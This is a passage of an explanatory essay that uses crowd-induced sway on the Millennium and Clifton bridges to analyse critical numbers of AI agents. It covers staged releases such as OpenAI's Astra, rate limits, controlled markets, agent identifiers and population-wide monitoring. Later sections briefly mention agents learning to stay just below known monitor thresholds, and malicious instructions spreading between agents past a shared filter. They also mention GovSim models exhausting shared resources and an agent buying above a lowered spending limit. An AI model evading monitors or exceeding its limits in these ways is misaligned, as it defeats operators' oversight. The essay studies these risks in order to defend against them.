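The size of a bridge's sway gives an operator little warning that the crowd is nearing the critical number. According to Ingenia, the Millennium Bridge showed no evidence of the effect until the crowd reached that number. But engineers can measure how much damping is left by giving the deck a small push and timing how long the movement takes to die away.

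On the north span, a small sway halves in 14 seconds when nobody is walking and in 28 seconds with 80 people. Those 80 people have cut the rate of decay by half. If each walker reduces the rate by the same amount, it will reach zero at 160 people, so engineers could estimate the limit with a crowd half that size. The estimate is sensitive to measurement error, though. If they measured 26 seconds instead of 28, they would predict a limit of about 173 and wrongly conclude that a crowd of 170 was safe.

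Someone running a shared job queue could hold up all the jobs for a second and time how long the backlog takes to clear. If it takes longer after each increase in the number of agents, the population is probably approaching a limit. This is the best case for gradual adoption, because the warning comes before any harm occurs.

The calculation fails if the agents change how they respond as conditions worsen, for instance by starting to write programs to send their requests, as Anthropic's agents did. Correlated failure may also come without warning, since 97 weeks without a failure are no evidence against a fault that will stop every copy of a model on a later date.

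### The Millennium Bridge on its second day

Gradual adoption also requires someone who can control the number of agents, and two bridges show how hard that can be even when the agents are pedestrians. The Millennium Bridge opened on Saturday, 10 June 2000. BBC News' *'Wobbly' Millennium Bridge marks 25th anniversary* (2025) reports that staff restricted access on the Sunday because of the swaying and closed the bridge on the Monday evening. The shaking still returned from time to time on the Sunday, according to *Dynamic Results* (Taylor, 2002), an article by the head of the company that made the bridge's dampers.

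The Sunday limit was probably too high, since the sway had died down on the Saturday when enough people left. The north span's critical number of 160 is about two people per metre, and the centre span should start to sway at roughly half that density. One person per metre is only about 300 people spread evenly over the whole bridge. Up to 2,000 had been on it at once on the Saturday, so halving the crowd would still have left more than three times that number. A limit for the whole bridge also can't stop people from gathering in the middle of one span.

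The opening effectively took the crowd from almost nobody to 2,000 people in a single step. If staff had admitted people gradually, they would probably have noticed the first sway with a few hundred on the deck and known roughly what limit to enforce. Instead they had to work down from too many people, and each limit that was still too high caused more swaying.

Taylor adds that the owner rejected a cap on numbers, even as a temporary measure. Taylor's company sold an alternative, so he had an interest in saying so, but Arup's engineers also wrote in Ingenia that they looked for ways to avoid greatly restricting use of the bridge. When the engineers tested the repaired bridge in January 2002, they did increase the crowd in stages, starting with groups drawn from 700 people and later sending 2,000 office workers across from fenced compounds at each end. The fences let them control the number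 of walkers, which the staff couldn't do on opening day.

### Why Clifton closes instead

The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol has a known limit and only two entrances, but its managers don't try to enforce the limit when the largest crowds arrive. Each August, thousands of people leave the city's balloon festival at about the same time, so the managers close the bridge in the evenings during the festival instead. These closures began about 2004, according to BBC News' *Suspension bridge to close for refurbishment*. *Pedestrian-induced vibrations of the Clifton Suspension Bridge, UK*, a 2008 study, found that a crowd there produced quite large sideways vibrations "with sudden onset".

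The Clifton Suspension Bridge Trust closes the bridge to everyone from 6 pm to midnight on two evenings of the festival. It says it could safely allow only 200 people on the bridge at once, which would require turnstiles, many stewards and a very long wait. At a normal walking pace, people cross the 214-metre span in just under three minutes, so about 4,400 could cross each hour under that limit. A crowd of 10,000 would need more than two hours to cross, and the stewards would have to control the people waiting as well as those on the bridge.

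Closing the bridge is much easier to enforce. The trust also loses little by closing it, because the festival has a timetable and the trust uses the closed evenings for maintenance and inspections. A company whose customers depend on its AI agents would lose far more from a complete shutdown, and might not know when demand would peak.

### Who can control the number of AI agents?

Rival companies could keep their combined number of agents from growing by more than 10 per cent a week without sharing their plans, as long as each company kept its own growth within that limit. A new company could still push the total over the limit, since one that brings 200 agents to a marketplace of 1,000 raises the total by 20 per cent at once.

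Reducing the number of agents is harder to arrange. A population that is 10 per cent above its critical number has to shrink by about 9 per cent. A company with 5 per cent of the agents can't achieve that even by withdrawing all of them. A company with 40 per cent could do it by withdrawing fewer than a quarter of its own, but it alone would bear the loss while its rivals kept working. The developer of an open model can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

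The organisation that runs the shared medium is often better placed than a model's developer to limit how many agents use it. A marketplace or code-hosting site can refuse or slow down connections no matter which model the agents use. Within a single company's own systems, one manager may be able to control all the agents. The open internet has no single entry point where someone could limit their number.

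Whoever controls the number of agents also has to count those that are active at once and coupled to one another, because customer totals can be very misleading. If a company's customers increase by 10 per cent in a week and each customer now runs three agents instead of two, the number of agents rises by 65 per cent. If two companies with 800 agents each connect their data stores, the coupled population rises from 800 to 1,600 without anyone starting a new agent.

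### When removing agents doesn't undo the damage

Some systems show *hysteresis*, meaning their behaviour depends on their history as well as on present conditions. In these systems, a disturbance that starts at one number of agents may not stop until the number is much lower. In the examples so far, the disturbance was assumed to die away once the number fell below the level at which it began.

Suppose a shared computer can handle 100 requests a minute, and each agent normally sends one a minute. If a backlog forms, the agents stop waiting for replies and send every request twice, and the computer processes both copies.

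| Agents | Requests per minute with no backlog | Requests per minute once there is a backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45, so the computer keeps up | 90, so the backlog clears |
| 90 | 90, so the computer keeps up | 180, so the backlog grows |
| 101 | 101, so a backlog forms | 202, so the backlog grows |

The backlog starts growing when there are more than 100 agents and doesn't stop until there are fewer than 50. If a company reached 101 agents and then went back to 90, the backlog would keep growing, even though 90 agents had worked well the week before. The company would have to cut the number below 50, or stop all the agents briefly and empty the queue.

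Real systems behave in similar ways. Researchers measured both free and jammed traffic with 28 or 30 cars on the ring road in the baseball stadium, so removing a car or two from a jam might not dissolve it. John Nagle expected a congested computer network to stay congested for the same reason as the invented queue. The Millennium Bridge recovered much more easily, though Belykh and colleagues note that one of their models is prone to hysteresis because its simulated walkers can settle into different rhythms.

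Even when the disturbance stops, its consequences may remain. Belykh and colleagues list a 2010 disaster in Cambodia in which a bridge carrying more than 7,000 people to a water festival began to sway. Lowering the number of people on the deck would have stopped the sway, but people panicked, and 456 died in the stampede to get off. AI agents could likewise delete records or publish private data before anyone removed the agents.

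Withdrawing many agents at once can itself be dangerous. In the flash crash, trading firms that paused for good reasons left some shares with almost no buyers, and the Virginia data centres disturbed the grid by disconnecting at the same time. If a company stops 10,000 AI agents mid-task, some may leave payments half processed or files locked. Plans for adding agents gradually need an equally careful procedure for removing them.

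### The agents change during the wait

The stepwise method also assumes that agents behave the same way in the last week as in the first, but AI models seldom stay the same for that long. GPT-6 Astra appeared just over a year after GPT-5, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A company that had begun the 97-week schedule with GPT-5 would have been a little over halfway through when the new model appeared, and a new model may have a lower critical number.

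A company can reduce this problem by introducing the new version in steps too. Suppose a population is at 75 per cent of its critical number, and agents using the new model respond twice as strongly to the shared medium. Switching them all at once would take the population to 150 per cent. If the company instead switches a tenth of the agents each week, the population rises to 82.5, 90 and 97.5 per cent in the first three weeks and 105 per cent in the fourth. The company could then switch the most recent tenth back while most agents were still using the old version.

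Gradual adoption works best if the agents don't leave lasting traces. Messages, stored memories and changes to shared files can remain after a company restores the old model, and other agents may keep acting on them. New instructions or tools can also change an agent's behaviour without a new model, so the company would have to introduce those gradually too.

### How OpenAI released Astra

AI companies already release some models in stages, but usually for reasons largely unrelated to a critical number. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of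 testers, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI intended to monitor how the model performed in this group and widen access once it was confident in the results. This is close to raising a number in steps, since the company would observe each stage before starting the next.

General access expanded much faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that a day later it was reaching business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, with those paying $20 next. OpenAI also promised that within days software developers could call the model directly from their programs, and that it would be available through Microsoft's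 and Amazon's cloud services. Gulf News reports that people on the free or cheapest paid plans would not get access.

*Path to Astra* defines these stages by who may use the model and for what, and sets no limit on how many agents may run at once. That is reasonable for the danger OpenAI was addressing, because one copy of such a model could help someone carry out a serious attack. A small group of trusted testers can also find faults that affect individual users. But the testers may run too few agents to approach a critical number, and a day between stages of general access leaves little time for slower group effects to appear.

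Some of Astra's safeguards could help if trouble appeared. OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. When another program is using the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI can therefore halt agents far faster than a weekly review could. But because the monitor looks for unauthorised actions, it could miss a group of agents overloading a service with permitted requests. OpenAI also warns that the monitoring may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and many simultaneous interruptions could create a withdrawal problem.

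Companies also commonly set *rate limits*, which cap how many requests each customer can send in a given time. In the earlier job-queue example, 100 agents would keep increasing their requests without limit. If each could send at most 2 requests a minute, the total would be at most 200 a minute and the delay would settle at 10 seconds. A company can also lower everybody's limit quickly, without choosing which customers to remove. But ten times as many customers can still send ten times as many requests, because the limit applies to each customer and not to the total.

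Judging by the available counts of agents, companies may be able to move between very different group sizes without testing those in between. Anthropic's game-building experiment had at most 80 agents working together, while OpenAI's July test had about 1,200 running. Those were different companies and tasks, but growing from 80 agents to 1,200 at 10 per cent a week would take 29 weeks.

Customers may not tolerate waits that long. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's staggered release frustrated users, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon. OpenAI had accepted a delay of several weeks because of a danger it could measure in one model. Waiting almost two years to look for a critical number that may not exist would be much harder to justify to customers, especially if a rival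 offered a similar model immediately.

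## What reduces the hazard besides limiting the number of agents?

Limiting the number of agents makes a bridge, a road or an AI service less useful, so engineers often look for ways to let many agents use it safely. The table sorts these remedies by what they change.

| What the remedy changes | Engineering case | Closest equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Less coordination | Soldiers break step on a bridge | Agents retry at random times |
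| More damping | Dampers on the Millennium Bridge | Charges that discourage extra requests |
| Weaker coupling | Longer gaps between cruise-controlled cars | Separate markets, fixed forms for messages |
| More diversity | German solar panels switch off at different frequencies | Different underlying models |
| An automatic halt | The five-second pause in E-mini trading | Circuit breakers in agent markets |
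| A rule inside every agent | Internet hosts slow down when they lose packets | Agents slow down when a service is struggling |

Arup chose to add damping to the Millennium Bridge, using 37 fluid-filled dampers, most of them under the deck. Arup's engineers write in Ingenia that they designed for two people per square metre, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 at the busiest point of the opening day. For the centre span's slowest sway, this required a damping ratio of more than 20 per cent, at least roughly twenty times the original. The critical number of walkers rises in proportion to the damping, and walkers don't have to change their behaviour.

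Arup's engineers also considered stiffening the bridge until walkers could no longer excite it. The centre span's lowest sideways frequency would have had to rise about threefold, from 0.49 Hz to above 1.3 Hz. Frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so the span would have needed nine times the stiffness, or more than ten times after allowing for the weight of the added structure. The engineers judged this too intrusive and slow.

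Most proposals for reducing the hazard from populations of AI agents would change the shared medium or the agents' own rules, and each depends on somebody adopting it.

### Controlled markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI agents do business with one another inside controlled markets that are separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved connections, and a person would check any action with outside effects before an agent took it. Monitored gateways would separate smaller markets within a larger one. These measures would weaken the coupling between agents.

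The market would also charge for interactions. A request costs an agent almost nothing, so it can send thousands, and a tiny tax on each would discourage that. An agent that filled a shared database with duplicates would pay a higher fee, because they make searches more expensive and less accurate for everyone else.

In the job-queue example, a charge that halved each agent's response to delay would raise the critical number from 100 agents to 200. A flat charge would have less effect on agents whose tasks were valuable enough to justify paying it.

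Reid and colleagues suggest another market rule, a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, to give people time to step in. But a delay can create the swings it is meant to prevent. Suppose a promotion gives one of two energy retailers 100 more customers than its usual share, and every hour shopping agents move enough customers to correct 80 per cent of the imbalance. Without a delay, the surplus falls to 20 after one hour and 4 after two. If each move takes effect two hours late, agents order more moves before the earlier ones have taken effect, and too many customers leave. The surplus of 100 becomes a shortage of 156, then a surplus of 215, and the swings keep growing.

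Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving agents reputations and requiring a deposit before high-stakes tasks. An agent would lose its deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating earns $1,000 and the overseer catches one cheat in ten, the deposit must exceed $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Pierucci and colleagues develop a similar idea into a "governance graph", which sets out who may act, what overseers can observe and which actions are penalized, so that following the rules becomes an agent's best choice.

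Reputational penalties might deter fraud or collusion, but they do little about agents that are individually harmless. They would not have kept the Millennium Bridge from swaying, because none of the people walking across it had done anything wrong.

A marketplace operator could impose these rules on everyone who trades there, but the agents' owners would have to accept higher costs and slower service. Tomašev and colleagues warn that careful agents may lose business to careless ones, and suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and they acknowledge that many of its measures still need development.

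The market's boundary is another weak point. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, points out that a completely sealed market would be useless, but any connection to the real economy carries some risk of spreading a crisis to it. The volume of transactions could also overwhelm the people checking them, and anyone who took over the market's central controls could switch them off or use them against the participants.

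### Identifiers and records

Before anyone can slow or stop a group of agents, they have to know which agents belong to it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identifier for each running agent. The identifier could link to the person or company responsible and to certificates describing what the agent may do. If an agent creates helpers, the identifier could connect the helpers' actions to that agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the responsible party's name private unless someone needed it, for example in a legal case.

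Identifiers could also make other limits enforceable. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per owner. A limit on each agent would restrict little there, because anyone who wanted more capacity could register more agents. A limit on each owner would be much harder to evade if the identifiers were reliable.

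*Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a working prototype that checks the user's biometric data and proves cryptographically that the agent is running its registered code. However, such checks become useful only when enough websites and other agents recognise them.

Investigators also need records. Tomašev and colleagues want a log in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so that any later change is detectable. When agents belong to different companies, each company has only part of the record. Reid and colleagues therefore propose shared identifiers and records that each company signs. A signature commits the company to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true.

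Identifiers bring their own risks. Attackers can steal them, or use leaked activity logs to find agents worth targeting. Linking agents to people also reduces anonymity, which whistleblowers may need. Certificates can create false confidence. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than the others, probably because dubious sites had more to gain from certification.

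Chan and colleagues also suggest that digital services give agents a separate entrance, which the operator could close during an incident while people kept using the ordinary one. Agents would need an incentive to use the separate entrance, such as higher rate limits. The researchers warned in 2025 that this incentive would weaken as agents learned to use websites designed for people. By 2026, agents built with the open-source software OpenClaw could check in for flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web.

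### Spending and rate limits

Whoever runs the shared medium can cap how much money or computing power each agent uses, as well as how often it may act.

Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, an experiment in which language models shared resources such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. A company that restrains only its own agents would lose out to rivals that take more, so Reid and colleagues argue that a shared authority has to enforce the limit. Human communities have preserved common resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated penalties. That is encouraging evidence for quotas, but AI agents may respond to penalties differently than people do.

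Where a limit is enforced also matters. In a hypothetical case from the same study, a purchasing agent checks its spending limit once, at the start of several days of negotiation. Its owner then lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent agrees to a price above the new limit. A payment system that checked the limit at the moment of purchase would have stopped the deal.

Limits can also cause agents to act at the same time. If 1,000 agents have used up a daily allowance that renews at midnight, they can all start again then. Similarly, if a busy service turns away 1,000 agents and tells each to try again in 60 seconds, it gets 1,000 requests at once a minute later. If each agent instead retries at a random moment within that minute, the service gets about 17 requests a second.

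### When every agent follows the same safety rule

Developers can also build protection into the agents, such as a filter that looks for malicious instructions in incoming messages. These instructions can spread between agents like a computer virus. If each compromised agent sends them to two others, a filter that stops 60 per cent of these messages reduces the average number of agents each one infects to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. With a filter that stops only 40 per cent, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak grows.

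That calculation assumes that each agent's filter has an independent chance of catching the message. If all the agents use the same filter, a message that gets past one will probably get past the rest, and each compromised agent again infects two others. A filter that performs well on average may therefore fail completely against a particular attack.

Fixed forms for messages between agents are more likely to help even when everybody uses them. They leave less room than free text for misunderstandings or secret agreements, and the receiving agent can see when a field is blank. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. But a form can't correct an entry that is plausible but wrong, and two companies may still interpret a field such as "delivery" differently.

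A shared rule for stopping can be more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 agents must stop work when 5 per cent of requests to a shared service fail. They all stop together, and when the service recovers they all restart and may overload it again. A test of one agent would not reveal this problem. It would be safer for agents to slow down gradually and at slightly different points, as the converted German solar panels do. Tomašev and colleagues also call for procedures that let agents resume work safely after an interruption.

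### Different underlying models

A company can reduce correlated failure by checking which of its agents share a model, training data or instructions, and varying what they share. This is much harder across companies, because outsiders often can't tell which model an agent uses. A marketplace could require disclosure, but nobody has the authority to demand it on the open internet.

Diversity among agents makes a total failure less likely but a partial failure more likely. Suppose 1,000 agents use one model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that stops them all. If the agents are instead split equally among four models, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of such a fault, the chance of losing at least 250 agents rises to about 4 in 10,000, while the chance of losing 500 or more falls to about 1 in 17 million.

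Using four models makes a disaster far less likely if the system can tolerate 300 agents failing, but four times as likely if it can tolerate only 200 failures. The benefit would also be smaller in practice than the 1 in 17 million figure implies, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Different models can also follow incompatible conventions, as the American and Indian driving models did when they met an emergency vehicle. And diversity doesn't necessarily remove feedback. If different walkers have the same average σ, mixing them doesn't change a bridge's critical number.

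### Monitoring whole populations

Some hazards show up only in data covering many agents. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three sellers, profit margins then rose by roughly 36 per cent, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. An inspector looking at one station would have seen a program responding sensibly to its competitors' prices.

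A marketplace operator could look for such patterns among AI agents by monitoring for prices that move together or large numbers of customers switching at once. Tomašev and colleagues propose linking this monitoring to graduated circuit breakers. The market might first raise charges or slow its busiest agents, and pause all non-essential activity only if that failed. Companies would have to share data about their agents, and they may be reluctant to give it to a competitor's platform.

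Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A monitor that checks a market every minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, that is about 53 false alarms a year. Fully halting the market each time could do more harm than the hazard, and responding gradually reduces that harm.

Agents may also learn to stay just below a known threshold, so both research groups recommend keeping the triggers secret. But then honest companies can't predict when a halt will come or prepare for it. On the open internet, there may be no operator who can monitor all the agents.

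### What companies and governments have adopted

Payment companies already use one form of agent identification. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a customer authorise an agent to buy things and notifies the merchant and banks that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced similar systems over the same period. These systems make agents easier to recognise, but that alone won't stop a surge of purchases.

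Shared systems were less advanced when Reid and colleagues published their study in August 2026. Technical standards for digital credentials existed, but no widely trusted organisation issued such credentials to agents. The researchers found no working reputation system that could resist fake identities and correct for agents' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism. No standards body had brought operators together to plan a halt across several platforms, and it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering one.

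Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, and Australia's cybersecurity agency and its Five Eyes intelligence partners have also published guidance. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on governing single agents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help companies do this. But that duty doesn't require agents to identify themselves to one another.

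The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely designed agents to coordinate across different parts of a business, let alone with other firms. A single company can already stagger retries, enforce spending limits and use fixed message formats, but common identifiers and a way to halt agents across platforms need agreement among many organisations. Reid and colleagues warn that these shared measures could become very expensive or impossible to add once large populations of agents are running.
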